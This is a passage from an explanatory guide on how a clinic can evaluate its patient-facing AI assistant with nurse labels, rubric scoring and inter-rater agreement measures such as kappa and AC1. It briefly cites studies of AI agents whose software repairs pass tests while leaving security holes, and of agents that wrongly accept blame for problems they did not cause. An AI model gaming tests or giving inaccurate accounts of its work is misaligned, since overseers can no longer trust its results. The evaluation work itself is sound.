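| Did not ask for needed information | 5 | 4 | 9 | 410 |
| Missed an emergency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| All | 60 | 8 | 68 | 1,320 |

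The nurses saw repeated answers most often, but missing questions are the most common failure once the clinic weights the counts. The unweighted counts overstate repeated answers because patients respond to them by asking again, which is one of the warning signals. The estimates for single categories are very rough. One unflagged conversation accounts for 90 of the estimated 100 missed emergencies, so the true number could be anywhere from a handful to several hundred. The clinic should still fix missed emergencies first, because they can harm patients far more than having to ask about opening hours twice.

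### When to stop

Husain and Shankar advise that reading can stop once new traces add nothing to the categories. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) made this more specific in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, stopping when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new code (a short label for a kind of failure). They studied AI agents that repair software, looking for repairs that passed the available tests but left or created a security hole. Starting with no codes, they collected 1,030 traces, confirmed 170 such failures and ended with ten codes in three categories. The agent left out a necessary protection in 48% of the failures, introduced a new weakness in 31%, and added a protection that didn't work properly in 21%.

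This stopping rule would be weak for a random sample of the clinic's conversations, though it is much better than stopping when the reader gets bored. After 100 conversations with nothing new, unseen kinds of failure could still affect up to 3% of conversations, or 600 a month, nearly half of the estimated failures. Most conversations go well, so most of the 100 could not have revealed a new category.

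Counting failures makes more sense. If the last 30 of the nurses' 68 failures all fit existing categories, unseen kinds probably make up less than about 10% of failures like the ones they sampled. The missing kinds may still be the worst. In Bai and colleagues' study, two of the ten codes appeared only once. One of these, applied to an agent that had reintroduced an old vulnerability through its test code, had the highest average risk score of the ten.

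### Forms of label

The clinic also has to choose how the nurses express a judgement. The table shows five common forms, each applied to the reply in which the assistant told a patient with a sudden headache to take paracetamol and wait two days.

| Form | What the nurse might record | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Counting failures |
| Five-point scale | 2, because the reply is clear and kind but unsafe | Tracking gradual changes in quality |
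| Choice between two replies | Whichever of the two is better | Comparing versions of the assistant |
| Marked passage | "all at once", and the advice to wait two days | Showing developers where to look |
| Rubric | No for emergency care, yes for the facts about ibuprofen | Showing which part of the reply fell short |

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health studies and found that five-point scales were common, along with rubrics that the studies' own researchers had made. People tend to average the scores, which can hide a dangerous reply in safety work. If 99 replies score 4 and one dangerous reply scores 1, the average is 3.97.

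Marked passages help most when the reply contains a false statement. But the main fault in the headache reply is that it doesn't advise the patient to seek emergency care, and the nurse can't mark advice that isn't there. She has to mark the patient's words that show emergency care was needed, so the form should let her mark both sides of the conversation. She still has to give a verdict, with the marked passages as support.

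### Whether pass or fail is more reliable

The notes on chat evaluation at hamel.dev recommend pass or fail over scores from 1 to 5, on the grounds that a yes-or-no decision forces a team to define success and makes it easier to agree on which conversations were good. The evidence only partly supports the claim about agreement.

Pass-or-fail labels seem more reliable than choices between two replies. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, the same three people gave both kinds of judgement. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 for the yes-or-no labels and from −0.02 to 0.23 for the choices. A pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) led its researchers to the same conclusion. If people think of a reply as either reasonable or unreasonable, making them choose between two reasonable ones adds noise.

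That project still kept a five-point scale for how closely one reply matched another in meaning, but used three levels for style because participants found five confusing. So the best number of levels probably depends on the question.

The comparison with scales is less clear. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a single person's ratings from 1 to 5 were modestly reliable (0.49 to 0.55), while the average of several people's ratings had acceptable reliability. These figures aren't directly comparable with kappa, because they measure how well ratings separate items along a scale and count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' average ratings were highly reliable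 on all three. Li and colleagues didn't test pass or fail, but they cite earlier research in which fine scales produced more consistent ratings than coarse or yes-or-no ones. However, averaging twelve people's ratings hides a lot of individual disagreement, and most of the clinic's conversations will have only one reader.

Yes-or-no labels also vary widely in reliability from one question to another:

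- In *MEDAL* (2025), annotators agreed in over 95% of cases on whether a chatbot had said something unsafe or false, but in only about 74% on whether it was repetitive. Some of the high figure may reflect rarity, since two people who never flag anything agree every time.
- In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of specific criteria for software designs, with a kappa of 0.75.
- Penda Health's physicians, by contrast, agreed poorly on the broader question of whether part of a visit contained an error.

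This suggests that a precise question matters more than the form of the answer. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) started from the hypothesis that yes-or-no labels are more reliable than ratings or comparisons, but it also asked annotators about 16 defined behaviours, so any advantage could come partly from the narrower questions. Adding an answer option seems to reduce agreement only slightly if its meaning is clear. When the model graders in *SLR-Eval* could mark a criterion as contradicted as well as unmet, their agreement fell from 94.1% to 92.3%.

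Converting a scale to pass or fail can create disagreements as well as remove them. Suppose the pass mark is 4. Two nurses who would have given 3 and 4 now disagree completely, while two who would have given 1 and 3 now agree.

The clinic should still use pass or fail for its main verdict, because it has to count failures and decide which ones to fix. The severity field records the difference between a clumsy booking and a missed blood clot, which is most of what a rating scale would have added.

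### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric replaces one large judgement with several small ones. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test for Chinese medical care, reports that the HealthBench rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

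Each criterion carries points, which are negative if the criterion describes something a reply shouldn't do. A language model marks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of the rubric's positive points. An invented rubric for the headache reply shows the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
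| Tells the patient to get emergency care now | 10 | No | 0 |
| Asks about or lists other danger signs | 5 | No | 0 |
| Explains the risk of ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Advises waiting before getting help | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 4 + 3 + 3 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 25, or 8%. If the physician hadn't thought to include the last criterion, the same dangerous reply would have scored 10 out of 25, or 40%. A reply that said only "This could be serious, call an ambulance now" would earn 10 points for the emergency advice and 3 for plain language, for a total of 13 out of 25, or 52%. A nurse would pass the short reply and fail the long one, but without the penalty their scores would differ by only 12 percentage points.

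The scores are so close because points for one quality can make up for the lack of another. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold for how well a reply covers its 30 criteria. The clinic could do something simpler and fail any reply that misses the emergency criterion, whatever else it gets right.

HealthBench is a better model for writing rubrics than for choosing conversations. According to *Medmarks*, a language model generated most of the conversations, and the developers filtered them for realism before physicians wrote the rubrics. Copying HealthBench in full would also be too much work, since 11 criteria for each of 400 conversations is about 4,400 criteria, far more than the clinic needs. It would be more practical to copy a smaller part of HealthBench, which uses 34 shared criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as referring emergencies.

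### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for healthcare providers, describes three phases in creating the examples. First, a physician has a conversation with the model, writes a rubric for it and gives a rating from 1 to 7. Another physician then independently reviews the realism, difficulty and rubric. A final review settles anything unclear. At least three physicians judge every example, and the final 525 come from 15,079 candidates.

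About two thirds of the examples come from physicians using ChatGPT for ordinary clinical, academic and research work, so the conversations are closer to real use than HealthBench's. But the scores can't serve as a failure rate, because physicians tried to make the model fail in the remaining examples, and the developers made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. The users are also clinicians, who describe symptoms very differently from worried patients.

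Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so the benchmark deducts 1.47 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters above 2,000. A reply of 3,500 characters loses about 4.4 points.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. They did worst on writing and documentation, where they scored 32.1. A busy expert may well leave out details that a rubric rewards, so the overall score does not mean that the physicians were wrong more than half the time.

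The clinic can check its own rubric for this problem by having a nurse answer ten patients' questions and scoring her replies. If replies that her colleagues consider safe and sufficient get only 45%, the rubric measures thoroughness more than safety.

Rubrics also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ranks medical AI, tested eight models on the original HealthBench and found their scores too close together to separate the models well. It kept HealthBench Professional, which still separates them. On that test, criteria about gathering and clarifying information had the lowest pass rate of eight types for seven of the ten leading models, with a median of 66%. After weighting, this was also the weakness that the nurses found most often at the clinic. But none of the five tests in *InclusionMed* is mainly about helping patients.

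### Criteria that change during the work

An expert's standard will have shifted slightly by the time she has read 200 conversations. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic checks. The participants gave a good or bad grade to a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Although they needed criteria to grade the outputs, they also worked out those criteria as they graded.

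Participants added new criteria when they saw mistakes they hadn't imagined, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model usually did. Two participants began with the rule that every extracted item had to be a proper noun. After seeing many outputs that broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with previous grades.

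This was a small study of developers working on a task that wasn't their own, and experienced nurses may have firmer standards. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adjusting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make.

New criteria are usually an improvement, but looser ones should be treated with suspicion, especially in medicine. A nurse who has read fifty replies that never ask about other symptoms may come to see this as normal and pass the fifty-first. The clinic should let any nurse propose a stricter criterion, but require the lead nurse to approve a looser one and write down the clinical reason.

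After each change to the scheme, someone has to relabel the earlier conversations it affects. Suppose the nurse reaches conversation 140 and finds a reply that recommends emergency care only in its last line. She adds a rule that this advice must come first. If 12 of the 139 earlier replies mention emergency care, she can reread those 12 in about 36 minutes. When a new case changed their scheme, Bai and colleagues also updated their earlier judgements and recorded the changes.

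The clinic should number each version of the guide, store the number with every label, and keep old labels when it adds new ones. Otherwise, if the failure rate rises from 6.6% in March to 8% in April, nobody will know whether the assistant got worse or the guide got stricter. With version numbers, a nurse can relabel a sample of March's conversations under April's guide to find out.

### Drafts written by a model

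Writing notes, reasons and severities for 400 conversations is tedious, and a language model could fill in the form for the nurse to correct. Zhao and colleagues used this method for 1,794 coding-agent runs with over 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. For each failed run, two people then separately reviewed the full record, checked the evidence and decided the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label.

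That kappa is high, and reading so many steps without help would have been too expensive. But both reviewers started from the same model-written draft. If the model named the wrong error and both accepted it, this would count as agreement. The kappa therefore can't show how often they would have agreed without the draft, or how often the draft misled them.

There is good evidence that drafts can steer people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions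 were.

The workers' labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance went up, because the model had influenced the answers it was marked against. The workers weren't experts and the themes were open to interpretation, so a nurse looking at a suspected clot would probably resist a bad suggestion more often. She might resist less often on a subtler question, such as whether the assistant should have asked about other medicines.

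After the first 30 traces, Husain and Shankar let an AI agent search for more examples of the failures the expert described, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. This is a reasonable way to find cases. For labels that will go into the reference set, it is safer for the nurse to decide first and then see the model's label, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). The second look was useful in that project because the model sometimes caught things that people had overlooked. The clinic should store both the nurse's original label and any revision.

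If the clinic can't do that, the nurse can use the draft only to find the relevant passage, then judge that passage against the written definition. A member of Dunivin's team checked a model's labels this way and rejected between 8% and about half of them, depending on the category. The team acknowledges that reading the model's reasons may still have influenced the checker.

The clinic can measure how much the drafts influence each nurse during training. It takes 20 conversations with settled labels, attaches a wrong draft to each, and mixes them with 40 that have correct drafts. If a nurse corrects 19 of the 20 wrong drafts, she is reading the conversations. If she corrects only 12, the clinic should hide the drafts until she has recorded her own verdict.

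## Measuring agreement between experts

Under the plan described earlier, a second nurse independently labels 100 of the lead nurse's 400 conversations. Suppose that she labels all 400 in this first round, because 100 would contain too few failures to compare. This takes her 15 more hours.

| Conversations | Both nurses fail | Both pass | Only the lead nurse fails | Only the second nurse fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
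| 200 flagged (with a warning signal) | 48 | 122 | 15 | 15 |
| 200 unflagged | 4 | 176 | 10 | 10 |

These are the nurses' first, independent labels. The totals in earlier sections, 60 flagged failures and 8 unflagged ones, reflect the labels after the nurses resolve their disagreements on 50 conversations.

Each nurse failed 63 flagged and 14 unflagged conversations, so their failure rates were identical. But they often failed different conversations. Of the 14 unflagged conversations each nurse failed, only 4 were the same.

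### Percentage agreement and kappa

*Percentage agreement* is the share of conversations that both nurses labelled the same way. It is (48 + 122) / 200 = 85% for the flagged conversations and (4 + 176) / 200 = 90% for the unflagged ones. It works for any kind of label and is easy to understand. But two nurses who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random which conversations to fail.

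*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It suits two people who each put every conversation into one of a few unordered categories, such as pass and fail:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the nurses would agree if each kept her own failure rate but chose which conversations to fail at random. In the flagged group, each nurse failed 31.5% of the conversations and passed 68.5%. By chance, both would fail 0.315 × 0.315 = 0.099 of the conversations and both would pass 0.685 × 0.685 = 0.469, for a total of 0.568.

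kappa = (0.85 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.65

In the unflagged group, each nurse failed 7% and passed 93%, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.870.

kappa = (0.90 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.23

### Why kappa falls as agreement rises

When failures are rare, chance alone produces a lot of agreement. In the unflagged group, the nurses agreed 90% of the time, and chance accounts for 87 of those 90 percentage points. They therefore achieved only 3 of the 13 points of agreement that were possible beyond chance. In the flagged group, they achieved 28 of a possible 43.

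In real data, too, kappa can be higher where percentage agreement is lower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model that got about 14% right, pairs of physicians agreed on 89% of answers, with a kappa of 0.62. For a larger version that was right far more often, they agreed on 83%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.66.

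If one person gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly 0 however often they agree, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports 0.00 for a question on which two raters agreed about 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for a question on which they agreed about all 14, presumably because of a software convention. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless every item got the same score, in which case the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

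### Agreement on failures

The clinic mainly needs to know whether a second nurse would fail the conversations that the first one failed. *Agreement on failures*, which statisticians call positive agreement, measures this for pass-or-fail labels:

agreement on failures = 2 × both fail / (2 × both fail + splits)

Agreement on fails is 96 / (96 + 30) = 0.76 for the flagged conversations and 8 / (8 + 20) = 0.29 for the unflagged ones. So if one nurse failed an unflagged conversation, the chance that the other also failed it is only 29%. The same formula for passes gives 0.95, because the nurses rarely differ about a conversation that one of them passed.

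De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend reporting both figures instead of kappa. They argue that a clinician wants to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis, and that kappa doesn't give this probability.

Some agreement on failures is due to chance. Two nurses who each failed a random 7% of conversations would score 0.07. When both nurses fail the same share, as here, subtracting that share from the score and dividing by one minus the share corrects for chance. For the unflagged group this gives (0.286 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 0.23, which equals kappa. So kappa falls in this group because the nurses agree less about failures, even though they agree more overall.

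The clinic should base its decisions on the nurses' agreement on failures, because its developers will work from individual failures and its reference set will store them. That agreement is 0.29 for unflagged conversations, so one nurse's "fail" on such a conversation isn't reliable enough for either purpose. But the clinic can't ignore these conversations, since they accounted for over half of the month's estimated failures.

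### Whether kappa or AC1 misleads more

Many researchers think a kappa of 0.23 is absurd for people who agree 90% of the time, and use *Gwet's AC1* instead. Like kappa, AC1 is for unordered categories, and a version called AC2 handles ordered ones. AC1's formula has the same form as kappa's, but chance agreement for pass-or-fail labels is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "fail" labels, averaged across the nurses.

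- Flagged: chance agreement is 2 × 0.315 × 0.685 = 0.432, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.432) / (1 − 0.432) = 0.74.
- Unflagged: chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.130, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.89.

Gwet, in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, argues that kappa's definition of chance agreement has little to do with how raters behave. A nurse doesn't guess when a patient asks about opening hours and the assistant answers correctly. She might guess on a hard case, so raters can agree by luck only on hard cases. Gwet can't observe which cases are hard, so he estimates their share as 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), or 26% for the unflagged conversations. Guesses between two labels match half the time, and half of 26% is the 13% above.

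That estimate is the weak point because it depends only on the failure rate. If failures are rare, the formula treats most conversations as easy to judge, but the rare failures at the clinic include some of the hardest, such as a polite, fluent reply to a patient with a sudden headache.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) is also how often two people labelling at random would disagree. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement, and it can be high even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. If each nurse failed a random 7% of the unflagged conversations, they would agree 87% of the time and AC1 would be 0.85, only slightly below their real score of 0.89.

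The last column compares the measures another way, by showing their values if the second nurse had passed every unflagged conversation without reading it.

| Measure | Flagged | Unflagged | Unflagged, if the second nurse passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on failures | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0 |

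Percentage agreement and AC1 both go up when she stops doing her job.

Kappa also has faults. It is unstable when failures are rare. If the nurses had matched on two more of their unflagged failures, so that both failed 6 and they split on 16, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.39, but AC1 only from 0.89 to 0.91. Kappa also tends to fall as the assistant improves, even if the nurses are just as careful, because failures become rarer. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes a defence of kappa by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. That is true, but it means that a low kappa may be due to the conversations as much as to the nurses.

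Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, think the choice between the two measures depends on how informative a shared "no" is. When aircraft engineers leave the same box unticked on a list of possible defects, their agreement is informative if they checked for that defect. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main measure before seeing the results, and reporting the raw agreement, how common each label is, and at least one alternative measure.

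For a clinic looking for failures, AC1 is more misleading. A manager who saw only the AC1 of 0.89 would think the unflagged labels were settled, although the nurses rarely marked the same conversation as a failure. If the manager saw only 0.23, they might blame the nurses unfairly but would at least look at the disagreements. Publishing the table of counts is the best protection, because anyone can then calculate all four measures.

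### Scales, severities and several categories

Kappa and AC1 treat every disagreement as equally serious, which doesn't suit the severity field on the nurses' form. A split between "critical" and "low" is worse than one between "critical" and "high". *Krippendorff's alpha* can take this into account:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Clinical considerations determine how much each kind of disagreement counts. Philipp and colleagues also asked their physicians to rate each question as easy, medium or hard, and counted a disagreement between easy and hard four times as heavily as one between neighbouring levels. Alpha was only 0.21 for difficulty, compared with about 0.60 for whether answers were correct.

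Alpha also works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, so it suits a panel whose members each read a different part of the sample. When two nurses each give every conversation a pass or fail, alpha is almost the same as kappa, and at the clinic it is also 0.65 and 0.23.

For numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*. In its simplest form, it is

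variance between conversations / (variance between conversations + error variance)

where the error variance measures how much ratings of the same conversation differ. De Vet and colleagues explain the idea with bathroom scales that are typically off by half a kilogram. That hardly matters for adults, whose weights vary widely, but it makes the scales useless for newborns. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, the result is 15² / (15² + 0.5²) = 0.999. If newborns' weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, it is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, although the scales are the same. If nearly all of the assistant's replies score 4, the nurses' ratings will look unreliable for the same reason.

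The average of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's ratings. If a single nurse's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four nurses' ratings has a reliability of 0.8, but the clinic needs the reliability for one person.

When nurses can tick several failure categories for one conversation, counting the boxes they both leave empty inflates agreement. In a worked example from Menzner and Leidner, annotators could mark a sentence with any of 31 kinds of bias. Two annotators had no label in common for one sentence, yet they agreed on 26 of the 31 boxes, or 84%, because both had left those 26 empty. Adding more irrelevant categories would raise the figure. The clinic should calculate agreement for each failure category separately, even if the rare ones have too few cases for a reliable result.

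If each conversation gets only one category, kappa also depends on how finely the clinic divides the categories. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page by the statistician Martin Bland, merging categories raises kappa from 0.13 to 0.31.

### The verbal bands for kappa

Researchers often translate kappa into words, using these bands:

| Kappa | Usual description |
|---|---|
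| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch proposed the bands in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977) as benchmarks for discussing one example, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes by how likely multiple sclerosis was. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients, with a kappa of 0.21. Most studies of agreement in medical imaging still use the bands, according to the review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*.

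By these bands, the clinic's nurses show "substantial" agreement on flagged conversations and "fair" agreement on unflagged ones. The clinic can't tell from either word whether it can rely on the labels. Kappa depends on how common failures are and how many categories there are, so the same band means different things in different studies. Labelling errors also differ in their consequences, so a kappa of 0.65 might be fine for judging tone but worrying for missed emergencies.

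Stricter bands don't solve the problem. McHugh, whose scale appears in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, calls a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate", partly on the grounds that 61% agreement leaves a 40% error rate. This treats kappa as percentage agreement, which can be much higher. The clinic's kappa of 0.65 came with 85% agreement.

Applying the bands to AC1 is worse than applying them to kappa, because AC1 is usually higher on the same data. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, 2013) reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of clinicians' ratings of schizoid personality disorder. It calls the first "moderate" and the second "substantial", although both come from the same ratings. Vach and Gerke describe urging researchers to switch to AC1 and then apply the bands as "whitewashing the deficits" of assessment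 rules.

The clinic would do better to base its target on how it uses the labels. For example, it could require that when one nurse records a missed emergency, a colleague would do the same at least 90% of the time. If the nurses fall short, two of them should read every conversation that might contain an emergency.

### How wide the interval is

These figures come from a sample, so each needs a confidence interval. With 200 conversations in each group, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of 0.54 to 0.77 in the flagged group and 0.00 to 0.46 in the unflagged group. The unflagged result is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to "moderate" agreement.

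The interval for the unflagged conversations is so wide because few of them help to estimate agreement on failures. At least one nurse failed 24 of the 200, and the 176 that both nurses passed don't narrow the interval. Both nurses failed 4 of the 24, or 17%. The 95% interval for that proportion is about 7% to 36%, which corresponds to agreement on failures of between 0.13 and 0.53.

If the second nurse had read only 100 conversations, half of them unflagged, the clinic could have expected about one unflagged conversation that both nurses marked as a failure and five that only one did. The interval for agreement on failures would then run from about 0.06 to 0.72, which is too wide to be informative. A sample of 100 can still show whether the nurses broadly agree on flagged conversations. To study agreement on rarer failures, it is more efficient to double-label conversations that at least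 one nurse or detector has already marked as suspicious, along with a random sample of the rest.

Published studies often have even fewer items. *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)* had two raters apply a checklist to 27 reviews of research. They agreed 89% of the time on an item about leadership. Kappa for that item was 0.46 (interval 0.03 to 0.89), and AC1 was 0.88 (interval 0.76 to 1). The narrower interval doesn't make AC1 the better measure, because AC1 may not measure what the researchers needed to know.

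*Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* calculated no agreement statistic for its 36 ratings, on the grounds that kappa would probably mislead. That is a fair reason to leave out kappa, but it would still have been useful to report how many of the 36 ratings matched before the raters reached consensus.

A clinic without a statistician can use the *bootstrap*. A computer draws 200 conversations at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Philipp and colleagues used this method, keeping all ten physicians' ratings of a question together in each draw. As they acknowledge, their intervals cover only chance variation in which questions they sampled, not in which physicians took part. The clinic's intervals likewise apply only to these two nurses and can't show how a third would label.

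### Running an agreement study

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, include a good protocol for a study of this kind. They tested AI agents that had finished a task correctly and were then falsely blamed for a later problem. A language model judged from the record of each run whether the agent had accepted the blame and whether it had used the available evidence. The protocol describes how experts should check those labels:

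1. Freeze the definitions before choosing any cases.
2. Draw 60 runs that cover every type of task, every outcome and every level of score.
3. Have two experts label each run independently, quoting the message or action that supports each label. They don't see which agent they are judging or how the model labelled it.
4. Calculate agreement from these independent labels.
5. Have a third expert resolve the disagreements after reading both experts' reasons, and keep the original labels.
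6. If a scoring rule changes, label the affected cases again before reporting anything.

The protocol alone doesn't show that anyone followed it, but the same appendix reports results for 60 runs. The experts agreed on 90.0% of labels about accepting blame (alpha 0.72) and 91.7% of labels about using evidence (alpha 0.75). Mao and colleagues don't give intervals for these figures. For the 90.0% figure, or 54 matches out of 60, the 95% interval is about 80% to 95%.

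The experts also sorted each run into one of six overall paths, again with 90.0% agreement, but this time kappa was 0.88. Chance agreement was therefore about 17%, which is what six equally common paths would produce. The researchers had deliberately included every path, so this kappa applies to a balanced sample. In ordinary use, some paths would be much more common than others, and the same experts would probably get a lower kappa. In a separate, less balanced check in the paper, two reviewers agreed on 93.2% of decisions about whether test tasks were ready for release, but kappa was only 0.64.

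The clinic's sample has the same problem, because half of it comes from flagged conversations. Pooling all 400 conversations gives a kappa of 0.60 and agreement on failures of 0.68. Weighting the two groups by their real share of traffic lowers these to 0.39 and 0.44. The weighted figures describe how well the nurses would agree on an ordinary month's conversations, so the clinic should report those, or report the two groups separately.

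The clinic also has to decide how to handle conversations that a nurse marks as impossible to judge. Philipp and colleagues left out any pair of ratings in which a physician had abstained. This is reasonable, but the physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the typical rate rising from 2.7% for the easiest to 13.7% for the hardest. Leaving out hard cases makes agreement look better, so a report should state how many were dropped. Seeing a reference answer beside every reply probably also helped the physicians agree, and the clinic's nurses don't have one.

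### How published figures mislead

Some published figures compare a person with a language model and are easily mistaken for agreement between people. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts failures of AI agents into 65 types. One person labelled the failures, and a model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reviewed them all. For failures reported on GitHub, the person and the model reached a kappa of 0.81 on the type of failure. When a second person labelled 150 of the GitHub failures without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output, the kappa between the two people was only 0.65. The paper clearly says that the 0.81 isn't agreement between people, but a reader who took it out of context would overrate the labels.

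Agreement between people may have been lower than agreement between the person and the model because software, including a language model, had suggested candidate labels during the original work. Shared suggestions can make labels match, as when nurses start from the same model-written draft. The gap didn't appear for failures described in research papers, where both comparisons gave 0.72.

Other figures are misleading because researchers calculated them after the labellers had talked. Suppose the clinic's nurses discuss the 20 unflagged conversations on which they split and resolve 18 of them, 4 as failures and 14 as passes. They now agree on 8 failures and 190 passes and split on 2 conversations. Agreement rises from 90% to 99% and kappa from 0.23 to 0.88. But they could disagree just as often next month when they read conversations alone. *Move Fast and Mend Things* avoids this problem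 by reporting agreement from before its annotators resolved their differences.

If agreement has really improved, the improvement should also appear on conversations that the nurses haven't discussed. Li and colleagues found a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. They then rewrote and froze the definitions, and trained the second person on a separate set of cases before the blind comparison. The kappa of 0.65 in that comparison is therefore decent evidence that the guide had become usable, although the pilot and the final check weren't designed to measure how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

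## Why experts disagree and how to settle it

The clinic's two nurses gave different labels to 50 of the 400 conversations, 30 flagged and 20 unflagged. A third person could settle all 50 in an afternoon. But the clinic should also find out why the nurses disagreed, because if an unclear labelling guide was the cause, they will disagree just as often next month.

### Disagreement between physicians in HealthBench

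*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses physicians' labels from OpenAI's medical test. For each label, a physician read a conversation and a model's reply, then recorded whether the reply met one criterion. In total, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels on 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

To find the source of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0. They then estimated how much of the variance (how widely the labels spread around their average) depended on the physician and how much on which of 34 criteria the physician applied.

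| Source | Variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular reply and how a physician read it |

Based on the square roots of the variances, physicians' pass rates typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, and pass rates for criteria by about 17. Differences in physicians' strictness therefore explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

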